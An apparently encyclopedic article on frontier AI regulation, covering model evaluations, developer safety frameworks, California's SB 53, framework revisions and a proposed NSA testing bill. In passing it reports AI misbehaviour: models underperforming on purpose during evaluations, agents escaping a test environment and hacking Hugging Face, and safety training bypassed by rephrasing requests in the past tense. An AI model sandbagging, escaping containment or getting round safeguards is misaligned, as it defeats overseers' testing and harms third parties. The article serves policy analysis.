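# Regulating frontier AI with both mandatory model evaluations and developer safety frameworks

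## What evaluations and safety frameworks are, and why regulators combine them

Frontier AI regulation is the law and policy that govern the most capable general-purpose AI models and the few companies that train them. Governments have two main instruments for this. A *model evaluation* is a structured test of what an AI model can do, what it tends to do, or what people can make it do despite its safeguards. A *safety framework* is a developer's written policy on how it assesses severe risks from its models, what safeguards it applies, and when it holds a model back. A country has a *mixed regime* when its law requires both, or requires one and uses the other to check it.

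*Frontier developers* are firms that train models above a legal threshold, usually of computing power. The threshold differs from law to law and is a proxy for dangerous capability, which is harder to measure. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, an early white paper, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) defined a frontier model as a highly capable general model that could have abilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. They acknowledged that this definition was too imprecise for a regulator to apply, and suggested starting with models trained using a very large amount of computation.

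Legislators took roughly that route. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes, American bills often set a high threshold for training compute, alongside tests of cost or revenue, while the European Union sets a lower threshold and can also designate smaller models. But developers can now improve a model by letting it compute for longer while it answers, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the *International AI Safety Report* that this could undermine thresholds that count only training compute.

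### A cyberattack test and the clause behind it

AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has built a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones". An attack on it takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours. Evaluators have a model attempt the attack several times and count how often it completes all the steps. AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and a late version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 6 of 10.

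A score like 3 in 10 has no consequence of its own, but a framework such as OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) can supply one. It sets two *capability thresholds* for cybersecurity, meaning levels of dangerous ability at which a framework or a law requires stronger safeguards. A model reaches the High level if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets". OpenAI must then have safeguards against misuse in place before it releases the model to outsiders, along with tighter security for the model itself. A model reaches the Critical level if, given tools, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or can devise and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target from a high-level goal alone. OpenAI must then halt further development until it has specified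 safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

The test does not quite match the clause, because AISI's simulated networks are small and undefended and the model starts with a foothold inside, whereas OpenAI's thresholds mostly concern hardened targets. Somebody has to judge what a result of 3 in 10 on an undefended network implies for a defended one. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of company leaders, recommends which safeguards a model needs. Senior leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

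The Critical clause became relevant on 7 August 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. By 1 September, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), further evaluations had persuaded the company that Astra met the threshold, the first of its models to do so. OpenAI released the model two days later, with what its *Safety overview* (2026) describes as significantly strengthened protections. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get the most advanced cyber features.

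A decision like this depends on an *acceptable risk level*, the amount of remaining risk at which development or release may go ahead. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices meet new legal requirements. In it, OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, and OpenAI itself decides whether the risk exceeds them. A developer can set out its reasons in a *safety case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Operators in older hazardous industries have long written safety cases, and some AI frameworks now refer to them.

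### Three kinds of rule

To make any of this binding, a legislator has to choose among the kinds of rule that Cary Coglianese and David Lazer describe in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003). A rule can prescribe methods, for example by requiring every developer to encrypt its model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It can prescribe results, for example by banning the release of any model that completes a given simulated attack in more than one run in a hundred. Or it can use *management-based regulation*, which requires a firm to plan and manage its own risks but leaves both the methods and the exact results to the firm.

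Using examples from fields such as food safety and industrial safety, Coglianese and Lazer argued that the choice depends on the industry. Prescribed methods suit firms that all work in much the same way, and prescribed results suit hazards that a regulator can measure at tolerable cost. The case for management-based regulation is strongest where firms differ and results are hard to measure.

Frontier AI fits that description fairly well. Measurement is the bigger problem. Bengio and colleagues point out that in mature safety-critical industries a system often has to meet a numerical reliability target, while computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantified assurance that an AI system will avoid a particular harmful behaviour. Prescribing fixed methods is also difficult, because the technology changes faster than statutes do. Anderljung and colleagues supported regulation but warned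 that premature government action could lead to ossification.

A duty to write and follow a safety framework is almost purely management-based regulation. Evaluations are harder to classify because the same test can be used in different kinds of rules. A statute that requires every developer to run a named test prescribes a method. One that bars release above a certain score prescribes a result. If the statute leaves developers to choose and document their own tests, testing is one part of managing risk. A rule about results depends most on the quality of the test. For example, a ban based on a model's success at attacking undefended networks would control the wrong thing if that success predicted little about attacks on defended ones.

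The idea of binding a firm to rules it writes itself predates frontier AI. John Braithwaite, an Australian criminologist, proposed it in 1982, calling it "enforced self-regulation". Each company would draft rules to fit its operations, and a government agency would approve the draft or send it back. The company's compliance staff would enforce the rules day to day, and violating the approved rules would be illegal.

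Laws that require safety frameworks follow at least part of this scheme. Under California's SB 53, a large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework, as quoted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). A legislature can leave out Braithwaite's approval step, but it then gives legal force to whatever standard the firm has chosen, within the limits the statute sets.

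### What each instrument misses

A test covers one version of a model at one time, and its result can quickly become outdated. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, an earlier version of Mythos Preview completed "The Last Ones", one of AISI's two simulated networks, in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later version succeeded twice as often. The later version also completed the other network, which no model had managed before. A certificate based on the first test would have been out of date even though no new product had gone on sale. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* similarly treats a one-time measurement as a lower bound on what a model may do in real use.

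Test results can also be misleading. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real deployment, and that in experiments some have performed below their true ability during evaluation. Safeguards that block the testers' prompts may fail against trivial variations. For example, researchers have bypassed safety training by putting a harmful request in the past tense. A test that finds no problems is weak evidence of safety when the testers had little time or access.

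An evaluation score also doesn't settle what a developer should do. Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos Preview and launched a programme worth more than $100 million to secure critical software. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), sceptics replied that GPT-5.5 performed about as well on a range of cyber benchmarks. If they are right, people can hold quite different views of the danger despite similar scores.

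A capability test also reveals little about whether a thief could copy the model's weights, how the company's staff use the model before release, or whether the company keeps its promises. Anderljung and colleagues observed that theft can happen before deployment, and that internal use blurs the line between developing a model and deploying it. Leading companies also have internal systems more capable than anything they sell, according to Bengio and colleagues, so a regime that tests only public releases misses the most capable models.

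Frameworks address many of these matters. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared the twelve company frameworks that were public in December 2025. Eleven covered the security of model weights, nine set conditions for halting a deployment, and eight set conditions for halting development.

The weakness of a framework is that the developer it binds also writes it. The developer picks the thresholds. One outside critique of OpenAI's 2025 text, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, describes the High cyber threshold as "pretty vague" and the Critical one as apparently "extremely high". Astra reached the Critical level less than a year and a half after OpenAI published that version. The developer also picks the scale of harm that counts. The *Preparedness Framework* concerns harms on the order of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of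 dollars in damage. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote with statutes in mind, uses much lower figures of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, close to those in American state bills.

The developer can also change its framework. On 18 August 2026, eleven days after the first warning about Astra, OpenAI disclosed that it was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI had good reasons to revise it, since the 2025 version had left the safeguards for Critical models unspecified, but it was changing the rules just as they had begun to constrain it.

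Two kinds of outside check can address some of this. In a *compliance audit*, an outsider checks whether a developer does what its own framework says. In an *adequacy assessment*, the outsider judges whether the framework, if followed, would keep risk acceptable. A developer with a weak framework can still pass a compliance audit. The outsider may be a public agency or a private firm. Some proposals would create *independent verification organizations* (IVOs), private bodies that hold a government licence to assess developers. Both kinds of check are rare so far. Bengio and colleagues found few external assessments of compliance, no standardised audits, and no established way to validate a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable.

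Regulators combine evaluations with safety frameworks because they serve different purposes. An evaluation by someone other than the developer lets a regulator check the developer's own account, and the framework settles in advance what must follow from the result. The framework also covers security and internal use, which the evaluation does not. The combination still fails if the tests cannot detect a dangerous ability, because no threshold is recorded as crossed and none of the framework's safeguards take effect.

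### From a white paper to statutes

Anderljung and colleagues proposed most of these elements in 2023 to address three problems: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse of a model once it is in wide use, and models spread quickly through theft, imitation or open release. Under their proposal, experts and other interested parties would develop safety standards, and registration and reporting would let regulators see what developers were doing. Mechanisms to secure compliance could range from voluntary certification, through fines by a supervisory authority, to licences.

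Licensing was the most ambitious of these. A *licensed operator* is a firm that had to prove its competence to a regulator before running a hazardous activity, as airlines and power companies commonly must. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung and colleagues thought AI licences were justified only for the highest-risk activities, where other approaches appeared inadequate, and they worried about the burden on small firms. Some of the paper's contributors worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, and Anderljung, Schuett and Trager, in their summary of the paper, called suspicion for that reason "healthy".

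The paper also proposed initial standards that anticipated the mixed regime. Developers would evaluate models for dangerous abilities and controllability, submit to outside scrutiny, and follow standardised protocols that tied the conditions of release to the assessed risk. The frameworks that developed first were less uniform. METR proposed the idea of a company safety policy in 2023, and the first one appeared that September. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. By December 2025 twelve companies had published one, but by METR's count only nine of these set capability thresholds.

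Bengio and colleagues cite a study that found AI companies had kept their earlier voluntary commitments unevenly, which gave governments a reason to go further. But the laws that followed in 2025 and 2026 stayed close to what the industry was already doing. CSIS found that the heaviest American proposals failed, while modest ones that mirrored company practice passed. The nine texts it compared all require developers to have a safety framework, publish at least part of it, assess risks and mitigate them. Licensing is not a shared requirement, and legislators still disagree about whether to require third-party evaluations.

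The main jurisdictions stood as follows, on the evidence of CSIS (to June 2026) and of Bengio and colleagues:

- The European Union has a law, the AI Act, and a voluntary Code of Practice that guides developers of the most advanced models in meeting it.
- California has a law, SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, a year after he vetoed a stricter bill.
- New York has a law, the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025.
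- Illinois had recently approved a bill, S.B. 315, that makes third-party evaluation an obligation.
- Michigan and Massachusetts had bills at earlier stages.
- The United States federal government had no frontier AI statute, only a June 2026 executive order under which companies may volunteer their models for testing before release.
- China has non-binding national guidance, the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, and voluntary pledges by 17 companies.
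- South Korea has a law, a framework act with requirements for "high-impact" AI systems in critical sectors.
- The United Kingdom has a government testing body, AISI.

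## The safety framework as a legal duty

Since 1 January 2026, California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has required the largest AI developers to write and follow a safety framework. The legislature had found that some developers' voluntary reporting was not consistent or complete enough. According to *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, the act has since inspired similar measures in New York and Illinois.

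### Who must write a framework, and about what

The act, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, requires only large frontier developers to have a safety framework. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. A frontier developer is anyone who trains such a model or starts to. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

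The framework must address "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft; or evading the control of its developer or user. A model that carried out thousands of small, unconnected frauds would probably fall outside the definition, however large the total loss.

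Within those limits, the framework must describe how the developer approaches ten matters:

- drawing on national and international standards and on industry best practice
- setting capability thresholds and assessing whether a model has reached them
- applying safeguards in response to those assessments
- reviewing assessments and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house
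- using third parties to assess risks and safeguards
- updating the framework
- securing unreleased model weights against theft and tampering
- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
- governing itself so that staff actually carry out these processes
- managing the risk from its own internal use of models, including models that get around oversight

The act lists the subjects a framework must cover but lets the developer decide its content. For example, a developer must explain how it sets capability thresholds but may set them wherever it chooses. It must also explain its approach to using outside assessors but doesn't have to hire any. An earlier draft would have required yearly third-party audits of compliance from 2030, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The act doesn't require any particular model evaluation. Testing is compulsory only indirectly, because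 a developer must follow its own framework, including any testing commitments in it.

### From publication to penalty

A large developer must post its framework on its website and review it at least once a year. If it makes a "material modification", a term the act does not define, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The developer does not need anyone's approval for the change. The 30 days seem to run from when the change is made, so a developer could apply revised rules for up to 30 days before publishing them.

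Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. The report must give basic facts, such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, how far third-party evaluators took part, and what else it did to fulfil its framework. It can put all of this in a system card, the technical document that developers commonly publish with a new model. It may redact trade secrets and details whose disclosure would endanger security, if it explains the redactions where it can and keeps the full version for five years.

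A developer does not have to publish a report on a model it uses only internally. For internal use, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies. These summaries are exempt from the state's public-records law. The public therefore learns least about the period of internal use, when a developer may be making its most important decisions, as the Astra case showed.

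The act makes the framework enforceable through a civil penalty. A large developer that fails to comply with its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the Attorney General can seek. The state doesn't have to show that anyone was harmed. For example, if a company's framework promises that an outside team will test every model before release, releasing a model without that test is a violation even if the model proves harmless.

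The act separately forbids materially false or misleading statements about compliance, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. This exception covers only statements, so a developer that broke its framework through an honest misreading could still, on the face of the text, owe a penalty. Since outsiders will rarely see a breach, the act also protects employees who work on the most serious risks if they report a breach to the Attorney General, to a federal authority or within the company.

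How much detail a framework needs remains unsettled. Singer and colleagues list this among the choices California must make early, along with which companies to cover and how to sort incoming information about incidents. The act gives no agency an express power to approve a framework or send it back for more detail. The state's Department of Technology must make yearly recommendations from January 2027, but only on the definitions that determine which models and companies the act covers. The Attorney General could argue in court that a very thin framework fails to "describe" an approach. Until someone tests that argument, developers can only guess at the minimum detail required.

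### OpenAI and the first alleged breach

The first public accusation came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had broken its own framework by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. It was the first model OpenAI had classified as High risk for cybersecurity. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the framework required safeguards to stop such models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these in place before the release.

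OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It argued that the safeguards were necessary only when a model had both High cyber ability and long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work independently for extended periods. GPT-5.3-Codex, it said, had not shown such autonomy. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified what it meant in the safety report it published with the model. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, replied that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already topped benchmarks for completing tasks independently.

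The accusation is credible but far from proven. OpenAI admits that it cannot definitively measure long-range autonomy and relies on proxy tests and its own experts' judgment, so its main factual defence is uncertain. But a court would first have to decide what the clause meant. SB 53 requires courts to interpret the act liberally in line with its purposes, which might favour the stricter reading of an ambiguous promise. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no outcome seems to be public.

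In a more serious event in July, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that SB 53 had not covered the attack, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the act, called this a mistake. The act's incident rules mostly concern physical injury and very large losses, but the framework duty also extends to internal use. If a company had promised in its framework to contain models during tests, failing to do so could be a violation regardless of the damage.

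California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack in November. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, and press accounts mention no claim under SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in what the complaint calls a "flawed and exploitable testing environment". He also calls the company's safety promises deceptive, as the Associated Press reported in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices. SB 53 provides for neither remedy when a developer breaks its framework.

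OpenAI's spokesperson told CBS News that the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). The facts are still incomplete, and the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports the state's complaint that OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions about such attacks.

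Private groups are trying the same approach. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which three other organisations joined, names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. None of the plaintiffs could have sought penalties under SB 53. If courts accept such claims, general business law may constrain developers more tightly than SB 53 does.

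### The advantage of a vague promise

The argument over GPT-5.3-Codex depended on a few words in OpenAI's framework. If the framework had plainly required the extra safeguards for every model at the High level, a breach would have been hard to deny, and if it had plainly limited them to autonomous models, the Midas Project would have had a much weaker case. Under SB 53, a company that writes its own rules therefore takes on legal risk when it makes a precise promise, but very little when it promises "appropriate" safeguards. It can also revise an inconvenient promise, provided it does so before breaking it. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, told Nolan that the alleged violation was especially embarrassing given "how low the floor SB 53 sets is".

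The legal incentive to be vague may not be very strong in practice, because a penalty of $1 million is small for a firm with revenue above $500 million. Customers, investors and prospective employees may also prefer a company with clear commitments. But companies' frameworks were already vague when writing them was still largely voluntary.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores twelve company frameworks for SaferAI, a group that works on AI risk management. Its 65 weighted criteria are adapted from established practice in AI and in high-risk industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It gives supporting quotations and reasons for each company's score on each criterion. The median overall score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%.

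They also calculated what a hypothetical company would score if it adopted the best commitment that any of the twelve had made on each criterion. The answer was 54% overall, and it varied a good deal by area:

| Area | Median score | Score with the best existing commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment (safeguards) | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
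| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

Most companies scored near zero on looking for risks nobody has yet identified. All scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, often because they relied on words like "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Their plans for a model that escapes control consisted mainly of research directions. Independent oversight was also largely missing. The median score for having a senior executive responsible for risk was 0%, and seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on internal audit.

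Much of the wording would be hard to enforce. Most companies wrote that they "may consider" major steps such as pausing development, or would take them "as appropriate", and often didn't make clear who would make the final decision. An Attorney General can't easily show that a company failed to do something it had only said it might consider.

The scores need careful interpretation because SaferAI's benchmark is demanding. Siméon Campos, who co-wrote the study, was also lead author of the risk-management framework behind the benchmark. The study measures whether a commitment appears in the text, not whether it is a good one or whether the company keeps it, so a firm with careful staff and a short framework would score badly. The text is still the relevant thing to measure for a statute that penalises breaches of it.

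### Revisions that readers can't see

SB 53 requires developers to justify changes to their frameworks, but not to list those changes. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, tried to measure what readers miss without such a list. He collected 43 versions of the twelve companies' frameworks and any explanations the companies had published for their revisions. He then traced 710 individual commitments through twelve pairs of consecutive versions from seven companies.

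Zhu counted a change as material if it altered a commitment's scope, its threshold or trigger, who had to act, how strong the obligation was, what the company would disclose, or what would follow from a result. He called a change "announced" if someone who read only the company's own account would learn of the change and its direction. It was "partially announced" if the account mentioned the commitment or its general class but left out the direction or substance, and "silent" if the account did not point to it.

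The company had published some account for eight of the pairs, and these pairs contained 392 material changes. Of these changes, 118 were silent and 134 were partially announced. Zhu's lenient rate counts only the silent changes and is 30% (118/392). His strict rate adds the partially announced ones and is 64% (252/392). The other four pairs all came from xAI, which had published no account.

Google DeepMind changed a capability threshold that had referred to AI research "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" from the rates of 2020–2024. The new version dropped the figure and referred only to "historical rates", while the announcement described the capability levels as "sharpened". Such changes matter for enforcement because a regulator can check a doubling more easily than a substantial acceleration.

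Leaving aside newly added commitments, Zhu found that 230 of 306 material changes to the frameworks, or 75%, weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. On the strict measure, companies made 70% of these changes silently, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment. Zhu does not infer intent, since the people who write change logs may simply be keener to describe what they have added.

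The lenient figure is more reliable. Anthropic's Claude models did the first round of coding and the reliability checks, and no human coded the material independently of Zhu. When two other Claude models coded a sample, they often disagreed with him over whether a change was fully or only partially announced, but agreed in 94% of cases on whether the company's account pointed to it at all. The rates also depend on the unit of text counted, and fell to 49% and 20% when Zhu counted whole sections instead of single commitments.

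The study's eight revisions are too few to show whether SB 53 made frameworks better or worse. The share of changes that weakened a commitment was 78% in the three revisions before the act took effect and 72% in the five after it. The strict rate of silence rose slightly, from 60% to 67%. There is no sign so far that the duty to give reasons has made changes easier to see.

### Anthropic drops its pause commitment

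Anthropic, the company with the highest SaferAI score, made the largest revision in Zhu's sample. In February 2026 it put into force version 3.0 of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Earlier versions had committed it to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under version 3.0, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

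The reason for such a condition is that a developer that stops alone loses ground to rivals that carry on, while the danger from their models remains. This is a serious argument, but if several companies accept it, only a developer with a clear lead would ever pause, and in a close race nobody would. Stelling and colleagues had already noticed that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, and warned that this could let standards weaken collectively over time.

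Anthropic's announcement explained at length why it was loosening commitments it had made unilaterally, according to Zhu. He counted 86 material changes in the revision, of which 56 weakened, removed or relocated a commitment, 4 strengthened one and 26 were additions. Even on the lenient measure, the announcement left out 27 of the 86, including the removal of a promise to maintain a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Anthropic had published redlines, marked-up copies showing every edit, for five of its seven revisions, but not for this one.

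It is also unclear how far SB 53 applies to the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic keeps a separate Frontier Compliance Framework whose provisions on updates follow the statute closely, and version 3.0 of the policy moved the company's security-audit commitments into that framework. OpenAI has both a *Preparedness Framework* and a *Frontier Governance Framework*. A company could keep its more ambitious promises in a separate document from its enforceable ones. But the act defines a framework by its function, as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, so a court might treat both documents as binding. No court appears to have ruled on this yet.

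### What a legislature could tighten

The best defence of flexible frameworks is that the science is immature. Singer and colleagues describe a dilemma for lawmakers, who may entrench ineffective rules if they act too early and may leave society exposed to serious risks if they wait. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by having companies, which hold much of the technical expertise, design their own practices and disclose the evidence behind them, so that later laws can draw on it. Stelling and colleagues accept that discretionary wording may be pragmatic given the technical uncertainty. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex gives this defence some support. There is no settled test for long-range autonomy, and a statute that set one in 2025 would have had to rely on a proxy that might already be out of date.

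Few companies name an executive responsible for risk or involve internal auditors, and uncertainty about measurement doesn't explain why. In SaferAI's results, governance had the widest gap between the typical company and the best existing commitments. Stelling and colleagues suggest that this may be because companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, whereas parts of risk analysis still have to be invented. A legislature that wanted to set minimum content for frameworks could begin with governance, requiring every framework to specify who can stop a release, who checks that decision, and what happens when a test is inconclusive. It could leave the choice of tests open for now.

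OpenAI itself has asked for some minimum content. In August 2026, a month after the Hugging Face attack, it urged California to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, noted that the company had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier. He also quoted Darren Kimura, whose company sells AI control systems. Kimura warned that such rules could form a "moat" around established firms, but said the protections might still be necessary. The framework duty already exempts firms with revenue of $500 million or less, so the new rules would burden start-ups mainly if lawmakers applied them more widely.

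Better notice of changes would demand less of developers. Zhu proposes that they list every material change to a commitment and its direction, in a form that readers can check against the text. He thinks a redline would satisfy this. He tested the proposal on Anthropic's next revision, from version 3.0 to 3.1, which contained five material changes. The redline marked all five, while the written summaries published with it failed to mention two of them on the strict measure. A redline doesn't show which edits matter, so readers could still miss an important change in a long one. Even so, the argument from immature science gives companies no reason to refuse, because a developer may need to revise its commitments often but can still report what it changed.

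A *ban on weakening a framework without review* would go further and restore part of the approval step in Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation. It is harder to justify as a general rule, because somebody would have to decide what counts as weakening, and some changes loosen a commitment in one respect while tightening it in another. A company might also have good reason to drop a strict test that no longer measures anything useful. Companies would probably promise less if they needed permission to retract a promise, and Anthropic might never have offered to pause.

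A narrower ban would avoid most of these drawbacks. Developers could revise their frameworks freely, but would have to judge any model already under evaluation by the old version unless an outside reviewer agreed to the change. The rule would apply when developers are most tempted to revise. In August 2026, OpenAI was rewriting its *Preparedness Framework* while still deciding whether Astra had reached the Critical threshold. Under this rule, it would have had to finish that assessment under the 2025 version, including its duty to halt development.

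## The mandatory model evaluation

Under SB 53, a developer chooses and runs its own tests and summarises the results. In a mandatory government evaluation, officials test the model themselves and the developer cannot refuse. No federal law in the United States requires such evaluations. The American AI Security Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives on 10 November 2026 by Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat from New Jersey, and Mike Lawler, a Republican from New York, would require them for the most powerful models.

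### A review by the National Security Agency

The bill assigns the testing to the National Security Agency (NSA), the intelligence agency that intercepts foreign communications and helps protect the government's most sensitive networks. The Commerce Department would write the detailed regulations in coordination with the NSA, the Defense Department and other officials, according to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology.

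A developer would have to submit a covered model for evaluation before first releasing it, and again before deploying a substantially modified version. A lot depends on what counts as substantial. If the rule had exempted the later version of Mythos Preview, for example, the mandatory evaluation would have missed the doubling of its success rate on one of AISI's networks. But developers update their models constantly, and if every update counted, the NSA would soon have a backlog.

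A release trigger also misses internal models, such as the unreleased one involved in the Hugging Face attack. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline of possible legislation with an earlier trigger. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, companies would have to assess the risks before training an advanced model or deploying it internally, and independent testing would follow.

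After submitting a model, a developer would have to give the NSA access to it and information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The training information can show whether the model was trained on the test questions. The safety test results tell the testers what the developer has and hasn't checked. The deployment plans describe who will use the model and which safeguards will limit what they can do with it.

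New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* describes the NSA's access to the model as "full". Full access would have to include a version with the safeguards switched off. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters that block some prompts and answers. A tester who gets only refusals learns that the safeguards worked against those prompts, but not what the model could do for somebody who bypassed the safeguards or stole the weights. The tester also needs the finished product, with its safeguards on, to find out how hard they are to bypass. If a regulation required only "access", the developer could decide which of these two tests the NSA could run.

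The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It could test cyberattack abilities on simulated networks like AISI's. Weapons abilities are harder to test because testers can't let anyone carry out the dangerous steps, so they have to rely on expert questions and harmless substitute tasks. MeriTalk's account of the bill's scope does not mention models that evade human control, which SB 53 counts as a catastrophic risk.

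The review would last 30 days, and the NSA could extend it once by another 30. The NSA would then make recommendations, such as adding stronger filters against requests for help with cyberattacks, and the developer would generally have to carry them out before deploying the model.

If the government does not complete the review in the prescribed time, the developer may deploy the model anyway. American merger law has a similar rule, under which companies that notify the government of a large merger must usually wait 30 days and may then complete the deal if the authorities have not acted. The rule protects firms from an agency that delays a decision indefinitely. Mike Sexton of Third Way, a Washington think tank, supports mandatory vetting in *Check Before Launch* (2026) but points out that developers release frontier models every few months, while an agency like the Food and Drug Administration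 can take years to act.

The drawback is that an unfinished review clears a model just as a finished review with no findings does. An agency with too few testers would clear models by default, most likely when several developers submitted models at once or when the standard tests didn't fit an unusual model. A legislature could keep the deadline but soften its effect by adopting Sexton's suggestion to release models in tiers, starting with trusted defenders of critical infrastructure. If the NSA ran out of time, the developer could release the model only to that first tier until the review was complete.

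There is also dispute over how much power the recommendations should carry. Anthropic has circulated a draft bill under which only the Commerce Department could try to halt a model, and only by asking a federal judge, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). A judge can check an agency that overreaches, but the government would have to prove its case about a new technology as the release date approached. Under Gottheimer and Lawler's bill, the developer has to satisfy the testers first, so the firm bears the burden of delay for up to 60 days and the public bears it after that.

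The bill is a long way from becoming law. In November it was before two House committees, Energy and Commerce and Intelligence, and it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the new Congress begins in January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will then control both chambers, so Gottheimer could reintroduce the bill in a House more likely to support it. Similar ideas have failed before. A 2024 bill would have created a federal office to evaluate models for national security risks and banned the deployment of risky ones, but AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) now lists it as defunct.

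### Testing by agreement

American developers already submit models to the government voluntarily. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which directed agencies to design a voluntary framework for testing models before release. The order opens with a refusal to stifle innovation "with overly burdensome regulation" (White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026).

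Unlike the thresholds in most AI laws, the trigger for evaluation depends on what a model can do, not on how much computing power its developer used. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. This approach would catch a small but dangerous model that a compute threshold missed. However, somebody has to test a model's abilities first to find out whether it needs evaluation. Akin's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* explains that developers can ask the government whether it considers their model covered.

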